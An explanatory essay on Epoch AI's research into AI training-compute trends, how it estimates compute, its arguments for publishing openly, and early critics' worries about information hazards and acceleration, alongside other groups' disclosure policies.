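# Epoch AI's case for publishing AI trend research openly, and its early critics

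## What Epoch AI is and what its trend research contains

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that measures how fast artificial intelligence is developing. Its staff collect figures on the computing power, data, money and hardware that go into AI models, publish them in open databases, and extrapolate from them. The UK government and the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, cite the results. Some people in the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and forum writers who try to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI) have objected that this research may also encourage and guide the growth it measures. The disagreement is mostly about whether to publish the numbers, and much less about whether they are right.

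Most of the charts concern training. A modern AI model is a neural network, essentially a very long list of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to make the next output slightly better. For a language model, the examples are text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the right answer is the next token. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. People write these large totals as powers of ten, so 10²³ FLOP means a one followed by 23 zeros.

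Scaling means improving models by training them with more compute, more data and more parameters. It has worked well enough that *Please Report Your Compute*, a viewpoint article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, ranks training compute among the best predictors of a model's performance. If so, a chart of training compute shows roughly how fast the field is moving and how much a company must spend to keep up. The spending estimate raises the question of an information hazard, which is a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as an accurate recipe for a pathogen. A compute chart is far less dangerous than such a recipe, and people dispute whether it is hazardous at all.

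### Founding, funding and first mission

In February 2022 six researchers, most of them at universities in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States, published a paper on the history of training compute. They were Jaime Sevilla, Lennart Heim, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu, Marius Hobbhahn and Pablo Villalobos. Together with a software engineer, Edu Roldán, they founded Epoch, now Epoch AI. Sevilla, who had studied mathematics and computer science, became director, and Besiroglu, who had worked at MIT and for the forecasting platform Metaculus, became associate director. Epoch AI's *2022 impact report* dates the founding to April 2022. A later description on its website gives 2021, which is probably when the data collection began.

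Epoch AI announced itself on its website on 23 June 2022 and four days later on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many people in the AI safety community write. In the announcement, it said it sought "to clarify when and how transformative AI capabilities will be developed". Transformative AI is AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. Epoch AI planned to gather data on trends in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from examples, and to build quantitative forecasting models from it. It hoped to inform the decisions of grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, and did not list AI companies or investors among them.

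Epoch AI's first large grant came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gives heavily to work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* records $1,960,000, awarded in June 2022 under the heading "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, acted as fiscal sponsor, providing Epoch AI's legal and administrative home. By the time of the impact report, Epoch AI had 13 staff, equal to nine full-time posts, and was trying to raise about $6 million for the two years from October 2023. Open Philanthropy gave a further $6,922,565 in 2023.

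### The 2022 compute paper

The February 2022 paper set the pattern for much of what followed. It responded to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*, which Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in 2018. They found that from about 2012 the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, a 300,000-fold rise in all. They already drew a policy conclusion from this trend, that society should start work on safety and misuse early. But their analysis covered only about 15 systems.

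*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 milestone systems going back to the 1950s. To count as a milestone, a system generally needed more than 1,000 citations, clear historical importance or a marked advance on the best existing results. The paper fits straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time, so each line's slope gives a growth rate. Before 2010, compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. From about 2010, with the arrival of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers), compute doubled about every six months. The paper also proposes a separate trend for very large models, which corporations began to train in late 2015.

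| Study | Systems and period | Number of systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Largest runs, 2012–2018 | 15 | 3.4 months | about 12× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | All, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17 to 29) | about 1.5× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Regular-scale, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months (4 to 9) | about 4× |
| Sevilla and colleagues | Large-scale, late 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (8 to 17) | about 2× |

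The last column is calculated from the doubling times, and the brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. Over five years, a doubling time of 3.4 months produces a rise of about 200,000-fold, compared with about 1,000-fold for a doubling time of six months.

Sevilla and colleagues attributed the large disagreement between the two studies to small samples and the assumption of a single trend. The corporate models that appeared around 2016 used far more compute than the rest, so a line fitted through ordinary models first and giant ones later is much too steep. The same mistake can also make growth look too slow. Alex Lyzhov had argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, because GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program of 2017. Separating the giant models from the rest explains both findings.

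That separation was also the weakest part of the paper. When Jsevillamol, Villalobos and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three eras of Machine Learning*, summarised the work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter with the user name StellaAthena called the large-scale category suspicious. It looked, the commenter wrote, as if the team had simply given a different label to a handful of the most expensive models each year. Sevilla answered that the selection was "half intuition and half convenience". A model counted as large-scale if its compute, on a logarithmic scale, stood more than 0.72 standard deviations above the average for papers within two years of it. The team later tried other cut-offs and reported similar results. The paper itself says that its authors are not confident in the distinction. (The exchange was about sampling. StellaAthena did not object to the team's publishing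 the data.)

Later data favour the six-month doubling time over the ten-month one that the 2022 paper gave for large-scale models. In September 2025 Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* still put growth in training compute since 2010 at 4.4 times a year, which is a doubling every five to six months. A November 2026 update from Epoch AI gives five times a year since 2020 for frontier language models, the ones trained with the most compute at the time of their release. The slower growth of large-scale models now looks like noise, as the 2022 paper had warned it might be, although the newer figure covers only language models.

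### How to estimate a training run

Few developers state their training compute outright. *Please Report Your Compute* checked the papers that won prizes or honourable mentions at three leading AI conferences in 2021 and found none that gave an unambiguous figure. Epoch AI therefore estimates the compute for most of its entries, mainly by two methods that OpenAI used in 2018.

One method counts operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the reasoning. When a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Training then needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, and this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, or four operations more. That gives six operations per parameter per token:

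training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in 2020, is the standard example, because its developer published both inputs. It has about 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) includes this calculation in an appendix. It uses the unrounded 174.6 billion parameters, and the result is 3.14 × 10²³. The formula is approximate. It leaves out attention, the operation by which the model relates the words of a text to one another, because this usually adds less than 10%. It also fails for designs in which only some of the parameters are active for each token, unless one counts only the active ones.

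The other method starts from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the training time, each chip's peak speed and a utilisation rate. The utilisation rate is needed because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, applies this method to Image GPT, a 2020 OpenAI model that took about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia V100s. At a peak of 125 trillion operations a second and a utilisation of 30%, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

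The weak point of the hardware method is utilisation. Epoch AI's guide suggests assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks, but utilisation in its own single-chip tests ranged from 30% to 75%, and according to the summary of the 2022 paper, the team often assumed 10%. A wrong guess can change the estimate by a factor of about three. The two methods can agree closely when both apply. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, OpenAI's analysts got 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by counting operations and 5.0 × 10¹⁷ from the hardware.

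OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and training data, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Without parameter and token counts, Epoch AI could not use the formula that works for GPT-3, so it relied on secondhand reports of how long the training had lasted and on what machines. *Please Report Your Compute* put the total at up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP soon after the release, and Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* later settled on around 2 × 10²⁵, about 60 times the figure for GPT-3.

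Epoch AI grades its entries by reliability, and it labels its GPT-4 entry "Speculative", the lowest grade. A "Confident" entry should be right to within a factor of three, a "Likely" one to within a factor of ten, and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of about 30. Taken literally, that margin means GPT-4 could have used anywhere from twice GPT-3's compute to nearly 2,000 times as much. For models whose developers publish even less, Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits curves to models for which both compute and scores are available, then reads the missing compute off the curve.

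Errors of this size affect the trend less than they affect any single point on it. Training compute rose by a factor of about ten billion between 2010 and 2022, so one entry that is wrong by a factor of 30 barely changes the slope. But if leading companies don't publish their figures, the newest points, which readers care about most, will also be the least certain. The point for GPT-4, for example, is an outsider's estimate of a number that its developer had declined to publish, partly on safety grounds.

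### Other outputs and the public database

By 2024 Epoch AI had extended the approach from compute to most of the other things that go into AI progress.

- Training cost: Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* took 124 systems from 2009 to 2022 and found that the cost of the final training run had roughly tripled every year.
- Hardware prices: a study of GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, tracked how much computing speed a dollar buys and how quickly that improves.
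- Data stock: Epoch AI researchers estimated how much human-written text exists for training and when the largest models might use it up.
- Algorithmic progress: Ege Erdil and Besiroglu measured how far better methods reduce the compute that an image classifier needs, and later work asked the same about language models.

*Can AI scaling continue through 2030* then combined several of these lines of research. For each likely bottleneck, it estimated the supply and the largest training run that supply would allow. For electricity, it calculated that data-centre campuses of one to five gigawatts, which companies were already discussing, could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, at least 500 times its estimate for GPT-4.

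This research relies on a database of AI models. It began with the 123 systems in the 2022 paper and had grown to more than 800 when Epoch AI opened a central page for its data. By November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, it held over 3,700. Other datasets cover AI chips, GPU clusters, and the revenue, staff and computing power of individual AI companies. According to Epoch AI's *AI models*, anyone may download, reuse and republish the data if they credit the source. The licence terms are the same for all kinds of user.

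### Four readers of the same chart

Regulators can use Epoch AI's data on training compute to set thresholds, since some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount. *Tracking large-scale AI models* counts how many models exceed various levels of compute. It warned that if compute kept growing fourfold a year, models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be over 1,000 times smaller than the largest models by 2026, so a fixed threshold would soon cover many models far behind the frontier.

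A safety researcher is more likely to use the slope to estimate when advanced AI will arrive. The 2022 forum post argued that, because compute was growing more slowly than OpenAI had reported, readers should probably double the timelines in any forecast that had relied on the 3.4-month figure.

An investor who wants to back a company at the frontier can use the same cost trend to work out what the next two training runs will require. An AI company can use the chart to see where its rivals stand, and perhaps also as evidence that the returns to scaling have not yet run out. The forum post acknowledged this audience in its half-joking opening about companies that "dream of replacing all these pesky workers" and had heard that processing power might get them there.

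On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter under *Announcing Epoch* argued for more openness "in the margin" but added that Epoch and others working on AI strategy still had to be mindful of how their work could do harm. Epoch cannot use a licence or a footnote to control who learns the most from a public chart. The question is whether publishing it helps regulators and safety researchers more than it helps the people whose spending it measures.

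## Epoch AI's reasons for publishing openly

Epoch AI has supported publishing AI trend research openly since it started. It has given its reasons in a launch announcement, a forum thread, a magazine article, a podcast interview and an essay by its director, Jaime Sevilla. Its three arguments are that governments need data on AI trends to write sensible rules, that AI companies would scale with or without the published data, and that people who know more about AI tend to make better decisions about it. The arguments depend on one another. Sevilla has admitted that publishing may speed AI up a little, so the benefits to people outside the companies have to outweigh that effect.

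### Informing policy

Epoch AI's mission named technical researchers alongside grantmakers and policymakers. A footnote in *Announcing Epoch* explains why, referring to a post by Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Shlegeris argued that takeoff speed (how quickly AI goes from moderately capable to far beyond human level) matters a great deal for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. Epoch AI had also released the dataset behind its compute paper, with an interactive chart, to help other researchers understand the trends.

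In its impact report for 2022, Epoch AI put more weight on government, saying it wanted to "enable better governance", partly by "studying which levers can be used to influence AI progress". It returned to compute more often than to any other lever.

*Please Report Your Compute* contains the fullest version of the policy argument. Epoch AI's researchers published it in May 2023, two months after OpenAI declined to disclose GPT-4's training compute. They asked other machine-learning researchers to report how many FLOP each final training run used, and gave six reasons for doing so.

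Epoch AI's first reason was reproducibility. Any rigorous paper describes its data and network design in detail, and Epoch AI saw no reason to treat compute differently. Someone who wants to repeat an experiment needs to know what hardware, cloud budget and engineering effort it will take.

Compute figures also allow fair comparisons between models. If a new image classifier matches an old one's accuracy with a quarter of the compute, its designers have found a better method. If it is more accurate but used ten times the compute, the extra compute may explain the whole gain, and a reader without both figures can't tell whether the method improved. Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers depended on a dataset of compute estimates for this reason.

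Another reason is that few organisations can afford to build large models, and if developers reported their compute and named the companies that provided it, outsiders could see how concentrated the field had become.

Two further reasons build on scaling laws, the observed regularities between the compute a model uses and how well it performs. More reported figures would make it easier to map compute to performance. People could then combine that mapping with a compute trend to guess which new abilities the next models may have, and roughly when. The researchers wanted to use these guesses to warn people in AI safety and ethics early, so that they could start on a problem before it arrived.

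The last reason is regulation. Capabilities and risks are hard to assess, particularly before a developer has trained and released a model. Compute is much easier to measure, and the researchers called it a "legible lever for external and internal regulation". A government could require special review and safety checks for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and a company could apply the same rule to itself. The researchers also argued for caution whenever a model exceeds the largest scale tried before. By their estimates, this had happened many times, since training compute had grown by almost 20 orders of magnitude between the Perceptron, a simple neural network from 1958, and GPT-4.

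They backed the request with their survey of prize-winning papers from ICLR 2021, AAAI-21 and NeurIPS 2021, in which they had found no unambiguous compute figure. NeurIPS encourages authors to report compute but does not strictly enforce this, and a description of the hardware and training setup is usually enough. Readers then have to guess how much of the chips' capacity was used, and a chip's peak speed also depends on whether it uses 32-bit or 16-bit numbers. Some authors count multiply-adds, each of which is about two FLOP, so a reader who confuses the two units is wrong by a factor of about two.

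The researchers attributed this not to secrecy but to the field having no norm for reporting FLOP and few reliable tools for counting them. Their own tests had shown that profilers, programs that count operations while a model runs, sometimes count too many or too few. They therefore asked the developers of PyTorch, TensorFlow and Jax, the software in which most researchers build neural networks, to add an automatic count. This would help authors who leave the figure out because nobody asks for it, but it would not make a company disclose a figure it withholds on purpose, as OpenAI had done with GPT-4.

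Set out in steps, the policy argument is:

1. Training compute predicts what a model can do, and so gives some indication of how dangerous it might be.
2. Developers and governments can measure compute, and governments can restrict access to it.
3. Without public figures, the people who write rules for AI would choose worse ones.
4. Publishing compute figures and trends therefore leads to better rules.

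The first three steps are empirical, although "worse" in the third also depends on what one wants the rules to do. Research on scaling laws supports the link between compute and performance, but the link from performance to danger is an inference. Sevilla has said most about why compute is useful to governments. In *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024), an interview with Daniel Filan for AXRP, a podcast on existential risk from AI, he said that compute is very important for AI development, quantifiable, and "something that you can exclude people from". Governments can stop a shipment of chips much more easily than they can stop the spread of an idea.

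It is much harder to establish what regulators would have done without the figures. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI imposed extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Sevilla told Filan of his "big suspicion" that officials had looked at Epoch AI's data and picked a level that no model had reached but that companies might attempt within a year. He also said he did not know how they had chosen the number.

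*The Researcher Trying to Glimpse the Future of AI*, Henshall's (2024) profile of Sevilla for TIME magazine, quotes Lennart Heim calling the database more exhaustive and rigorous than any other in the world. Heim was a founding member of Epoch AI and still affiliated with it, so he was not a neutral source. Henshall also found Epoch AI's work cited in the Dutch government's policy paper on generative AI and in a report on AI safety commissioned by the British government. The citations show that officials read the work, but government policy might have been the same without it.

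Epoch AI's *2023 Impact Report* gives a smaller example of how open data can help regulators. The executive order also covered models trained on biological data, and Epoch AI checked which ones exceeded the threshold. One protein language model did. The order was ambiguous about models that developers had trained on a mixture of data or had only fine-tuned on biological data (trained a little further on it). With a public database, anyone can run this kind of check, including the officials who have to fix the wording.

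### What the companies already know

The policy argument concerns benefits. Sevilla had addressed the main drawback of openness, acceleration, a year earlier in the forum thread under *Announcing Epoch*. A commenter had asked how Epoch AI chose what to publish, given that its work might add to the hype about scaling. On 29 June 2022 Sevilla described its internal rules in one reply and made a general case for openness in another. He wrote that talk of scaling was "unlikely to goad major companies to invest much more in AI" because there were "already huge incentives".

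A company that expects to make a fortune from a larger model does not need a nonprofit's chart to persuade it to build one. But it could still learn something useful from Epoch AI's publications about how to do so, if the same information would not otherwise have reached it at about the same time. Sevilla addressed this in October 2024, when Filan asked whether Epoch AI's research would help people make AI and whether that should worry anyone. He conceded that it was true "to an extent", since a better understanding of AI naturally helps people build better AI. But he said much of the work covered things "already internally known within companies", and he did not imagine it was "massively critical" to them.

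The two replies together form one argument. Major companies will scale regardless of what Epoch AI publishes, and they already know most of it, but most of it is new to regulators and safety researchers. So publishing teaches outsiders a lot and hardly changes how fast the companies scale. The premises are empirical, and someone with access to a company's internal planning could check the ones about companies.

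Sevilla offered no evidence in the thread, but some was available. OpenAI had published a chart of training compute in 2018, four years before Epoch AI existed. Epoch AI's founders later found slower growth, which would, if anything, have given an executive who had read both studies less reason to hurry. *Please Report Your Compute*, by Epoch AI's researchers, cites scaling laws from OpenAI and DeepMind and notes that compute requirements already inform budgets at large technology companies.

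Sevilla's 2022 reply was about major companies, so it did not cover smaller developers or investors still deciding whether to back AI. He also said that companies were unlikely to invest *much* more, which means they might still have invested a little more.

Another passage of the 2024 interview is in tension with the claim that companies already know. Filan brought up the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that people who work hard at forecasting world events can do about as well as intelligence analysts with access to classified information. Filan suggested that Epoch AI might likewise be better than the companies at working out AI trends. Sevilla agreed "to some extent", saying that Epoch AI was looking at the forest while the companies were "just focused on the trees". If so, companies may know each figure about their own models and still learn something from the overall picture,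 where Epoch AI puts most of its analytical effort. Sevilla can hold both views if the overall picture matters more to outsiders than to companies, but he didn't argue for that in the interview.

Sevilla was also unsure whether acceleration is bad. He told Filan that on some days he thought society would be better off with more time, and on others he thought progress should go faster, to reach AI that could help solve the alignment problem. A reader who is sure that faster progress is harmful will give even a small acceleration more weight than Sevilla did.

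### Better-informed people and better decisions

In his second reply in the 2022 thread, Sevilla also criticized his own community. He wished that people in the wider world, and in AI especially, thought more about how publications could do harm. But among people in AI safety and effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and funds much AI safety work), he thought "the pendulum has swung too far" the other way. In his view, they would gain from talking about AI more openly and seeing the "current best guesses" of those who study it most. A funder choosing between a project that produces results in three years and one that produces them in fifteen, for instance, needs some view of when advanced AI will arrive.

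Sevilla argued in a comment for more openness "in the margin." He was asking a cautious community to be somewhat less cautious, not to publish everything.

By 2024 he was describing a much larger group of beneficiaries. He told Henshall that Epoch AI wanted to do for AI what William Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on climate change, had done for climate change, and to "motivate everyone to think more rigorously about AI". Henshall's opening shows the disagreement Epoch AI faced. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, expected human-level AI in the "reasonably close-ish future", while Yann LeCun, the chief AI scientist at Facebook, thought it would take a long time. A politician who hears both men has no way to choose between them without some shared evidence. But the comparison with climate science fails in one respect, because a forecast of training costs may well help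 an AI company to plan, whereas a climate forecast doesn't help an oil company to drill.

Sevilla gave the argument its most general form in June 2025, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025). It goes roughly as follows:

1. By default, most information about AI stays with a few people who work closely on the technology.
2. Policymakers, journalists, other industries and researchers outside the AI companies have only "a limited and delayed view".
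3. If Epoch AI collects the data and publishes it, more of these people get a clear picture.
4. People who collectively know more about AI will make better decisions on average.
5. Publishing the data therefore improves the decisions that society makes about AI.

The first two premises are empirical and well supported. For example, only the people who trained GPT-4 know exactly how much compute it used. The third premise is also empirical, and governments' use of the database counts in its favour, although Epoch AI's information about the newest models is rather imprecise.

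Sevilla's argument depends mainly on the premise about better decisions, which he states as a belief without offering evidence. The premise is partly empirical, since one could in principle compare the choices of informed and uninformed people, but it also depends on whose standard of "better" applies. If a company uses a cost trend to time its next data centre well, it has made a better decision by its own standard, but a person who wants AI to slow down will count that as a loss. Sevilla also claimed only that decisions would be better "on average". He expected to disagree with some of the decisions his work informed, so he wasn't promising that each of them would be good. An improvement in the average is only partly reassuring to someone whose main fear is a single catastrophic mistake.

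Some readers objected to this premise when *What is Epoch?* appeared on LessWrong in 2025. One agreed that more knowledge should help by default, but wondered how far to revise that view after seeing three Epoch AI staff members, all far better informed than most people, make "an incredibly bad decision". This probably referred to colleagues who had recently left to found a start-up. The objections also included a reminder that people had once expected the internet to bring an age of enlightenment. A few bad decisions and one comparison with the internet can't refute a claim about averages, but Sevilla had not given any examples to support it.

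Sevilla argues in the 2025 essay that publishing research reaches "audiences we would not have thought of", whom Epoch AI would miss if it only briefed the ministries and safety researchers it trusts. An institute can only brief the people it knows about, and in a field that changes this fast it won't know in advance which official or academic will need a particular number. Unexpected readers are also the main risk of open publication. Sevilla told Filan in 2024 that one's work gets used in a "multitude of ways" and "you don't have control over that".

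### How the audience widened

Between 2022 and 2025, Epoch AI expanded the list of people it said it was working for. The original list included grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers, most of whom might use a forecast to manage the risks of AI.

In its report on 2023, Epoch AI listed contact with "policymakers, media, and the AI industry" as one of the year's accomplishments. It had advised the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the European Commission's research centre, and had given evidence to a House of Lords inquiry on language models. It also described itself as a resource for "developers and researchers at the cutting edge", and mentioned that Google had referred to its work when announcing the chatbot Bard and that Nvidia had done so on its blog.

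By June 2025 Epoch AI listed AI developers among its three audiences, alongside policy experts and journalists. Sevilla called up-to-date data "crucial for decisions in investments, governance and elsewhere". Paying clients by then included Google, along with hardware, energy and investment firms. He said their fees subsidise the public work, and that Epoch AI tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants do to avoid accidentally subsidising the clients.

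In 2022 Sevilla argued that publication was fairly safe because it would hardly affect what companies invested. In 2025 he gave informing investment decisions as a reason to publish. He did not contradict himself, because his 2022 argument was about major AI companies, not readers such as energy firms or fund managers. But if the data is crucial to an investor's decision, publishing it affects where the money goes. Anyone who accepted the 2022 argument because they expected publication to have little effect on scaling would need another reason to accept the 2025 one. Sevilla's reason is that everybody, including investors, should decide on good evidence, and that Epoch AI as an organisation takes no side on whether faster AI is good.

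The current version is broader still. *Making sense of AI*, on Epoch AI's website, includes a commitment headed "Publish openly", which reads "We default to publishing all our research". The stated purpose is to let other researchers build on the work, so the commitment also covers explaining how Epoch AI reached its conclusions. Epoch AI also commits to being useful to anyone working towards good outcomes from AI, "from governments to entrepreneurs".

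Epoch AI publishes its research openly by default, but Sevilla described several exceptions in 2025. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had commissioned work on compute trends, and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, had paid for an analysis of models trained on biological sequences. Both received short private reports on their own strategic questions, while Epoch AI released the underlying data publicly. Epoch AI also keeps some of its advice to governments on sensitive topics entirely private. It was also considering whether to test AI companies' models before release, which would bring it much closer to the information that it says insiders keep to themselves. Sevilla worried that the companies would require non-disclosure agreements that would prevent Epoch AI from sharing what it learned.

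## The early objection and the call for selective disclosure

### A question two days after the launch

On 29 June 2022, two days after Epoch AI appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter with the user name ofer asked under *Announcing Epoch* how the organisation decided which analyses to work on and how to communicate them. Ofer accepted that AI forecasts can be extremely beneficial, partly because publishing them informs a lot of people, but added that publishing could also get many people "more hyped about scaling up ML models", which might be counterproductive.

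Ofer's example was an Economist article that had printed data from the compute paper by Epoch AI's founders under the title "The blessings of scale". Epoch AI had mentioned the article in the announcement to show how widely the paper had spread.

Those words are the heading of a chart in The Economist's *Huge “foundation models” are turbo-charging AI progress* (11 June 2022). The chart plots the estimated training compute of selected systems since 1950, and the article refers to it once, when explaining that GPT-3 took far more resources to train than its predecessor. The excitement is mostly in the text, which reports that American venture capitalists had put a record $115bn into AI companies the year before and that the head of one research institute found it "flabbergasting" that models kept improving as they grew. The article also quotes critics, including the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth,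 who compared the field to people building a supercar before they had invented the steering wheel.

The chart probably did little to make the article's readers keen on scaling. The heading is better evidence for ofer's worry. The researchers had measured how fast one input to AI was growing, and the magazine presented that growth as a blessing.

Ofer argued that Epoch AI needed a sound process for such decisions, and added that this was not a claim that this article had done more harm than good. The comment received 21 points, the second-highest score in the thread, so other readers seem to have thought it was a fair question.

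### How a published trend could speed up AI

Acceleration means making AI reach a given level of capability sooner. A chart or forecast could do this in at least four ways, and ofer mentioned only one, attention. People who had never thought much about scaling see a steep line and conclude that scaling works. Some of them then start a company, fund one or change careers. The chart gets more people to act on the facts, even if the facts are old.

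A trend can also help a company plan its budget. Suppose a company in 2022 wanted to be at the frontier two years later. If training compute doubled every six months, it would need 16 times as much compute as the leaders were using in 2022, and if the cost of the final training run tripled every year, it would need nine times the money. If it had relied on OpenAI's older doubling time of 3.4 months, it would have planned for about 130 times the compute. The better figure could therefore speed up AI development by making the frontier look affordable, or slow it down by making the race look less urgent. Nobody in the 2022 thread made this argument, but Jonathan Claybrough came close in a 2025 LessWrong post when he complained that Epoch AI was informing investors.

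Claybrough also raised bottlenecks. AI development needs chips, electricity, data and good algorithms, and whichever is scarcest holds back the rest. If researchers publish which input will run short, and roughly when, developers get more time to find a substitute. This is probably the most serious of the four worries, because developers can do something specific with the information. It is a different worry from ofer's in 2022, which was about hype.

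The remaining worry is rivalry between AI companies, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues described in 2023 in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. They asked readers to imagine 20 major AI companies, each within three months of catching up with the leader. In this scenario, a careless company is more likely to win because the race is intense, and even careful companies feel pressure to cut back on safety because they perceive it as intense. The paper is about what AI companies publish about their own work, but a public chart that ranks companies' models by training compute could also strengthen that perception.

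The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2011 paper *Information Hazards* gave the term its usual definition, distinguished several types of hazard, three of which are useful here. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a dangerous fact that is already known. A table of training costs is closest to a data hazard, though an extremely mild one, and a warning that text will run out is closer to an idea hazard. Ofer's complaint concerned an attention hazard.

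Sevilla's point that companies already know most of what Epoch AI publishes addresses data and idea hazards but not attention hazards, which don't depend on anyone learning anything new. His point about existing incentives addresses attention, but only for major companies, whereas ofer had written about "many people".

### Epoch AI's publication rules

Sevilla replied about twelve hours later, and in one of his two replies he described Epoch AI's rules for publishing. Any member of staff could object when a colleague announced a plan to publish a paper or blog post. The staff then discussed it, and if they concluded that the harm outweighed the benefits, they didn't publish. If they couldn't agree, they sought advice from "trusted partners", whom Sevilla didn't name. Epoch AI shared some of its unpublished work privately with selected people, case by case.

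This policy is selective disclosure, with publication as the default. Somebody has to speak up to stop a paper, and Sevilla gave no list of what counts as harmful. He thought the policy had a good mix of flexibility and room for staff to raise concerns. It also depends heavily on who the staff are. Staff who think talk of scaling hardly affects companies are unlikely to object to a paper about scaling, and outsiders get a say only when the staff disagree.

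Zach Stein-Perlman, another forum user, asked how often anyone had objected and how often objections had led to major changes or to not publishing. On 1 July Sevilla answered that he recalled three in-depth conversations about particular Epoch AI products, none of which had led to a substantive change. But in at least three cases, he said, the team had decided not to pursue a project or had cut information from an article because it might not want to draw attention to a topic. He thought Epoch AI was good at anticipating what might be controversial and acting on it.

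So the formal procedure had changed nothing of substance, though informal judgement had led to several changes before anyone needed to object. Stein-Perlman said he had expected this and was surprised only that Sevilla had stressed stopping finished work instead of editing it. Sevilla agreed that most discussions would probably end in edits. The numbers are small, come from one person's memory and cover an organisation that was a few months old. Still, they show that Epoch AI acted on concerns about attention in 2022. Sevilla did not say which topics it had avoided, so outsiders cannot judge whether it chose well.

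Sevilla had also strongly downvoted Stein-Perlman's question. When Stein-Perlman asked why, Sevilla said he wanted to discourage more conversation on the topic. He also thought it bad policy to ask organisations whether they have projects they decided to keep secret, because those that do might have to lie. He then said he was probably overthinking this and retracted the downvotes.

The second reason has some merit. If an organisation says "none" whenever that is true and otherwise refuses to answer, its refusal reveals that there were some. But Stein-Perlman had asked how often something happened, not what the projects were, and Sevilla had given him rough totals two hours before he explained the downvote. Nobody seems to have learned anything dangerous from the totals. Such totals also let outsiders check whether a review process has any effect, which is otherwise hard to find out.

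### Calls for restraint elsewhere

The idea that AI researchers should sometimes keep quiet was familiar by 2022. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, announced in 2018 that most of its new research would be nondisclosed by default, meaning it would stay inside the institute unless staff explicitly decided to release it. One reason was the fear that its findings might help others build more capable systems. The policy covered MIRI's own technical research on how to build or understand AI, and had little to do with statistics about the industry.

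A closer precedent for Epoch AI is a long draft forecast of when transformative AI might arrive, posted in September 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, asked readers not to share it widely "in a low-bandwidth way", for example by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. Her stated reasons were that the conclusions did not yet reflect Open Philanthropy's institutional view and that the draft might well contain errors. People sometimes cite the request as a case of caution about acceleration, but she did not give that as a reason.

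The draft did contain figures that a company could use for planning. Rohin Shah, who edited a newsletter on AI alignment, posted a summary under *Draft report on AI timelines*. According to his summary, Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025 and perhaps low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2040, a figure based partly on how much cash AI companies held and how much they could borrow. She put the draft in a folder that any reader of the forum could open. Shah respected her request by removing the graphs from his summary, noting that they were easy to share in a low-bandwidth way, but he left in the numbers, including a median forecast of 2052 for the training run itself.

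Cotra's request was about format, and it would have helped with ofer's complaint too. People share graphs without the caveats and can give them new headings. The Economist's chart is an example, even though the newspaper cited its sources correctly.

Conjecture, an AI safety company, went much further than either. Its *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) appeared that July, a few weeks after the forum exchange, and credits Paul Christiano, Evan Hubinger, Eliezer Yudkowsky and other well-known safety researchers with feedback. Conjecture wanted to contain information that would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most things people can. Staff mark every project as secret, private or public. Only named individuals may know about secret projects, and only named groups about private ones. Any new technical or conceptual project that could conceivably lead to more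 capable AI starts as secret. Publishing a private project requires the agreement of every team member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

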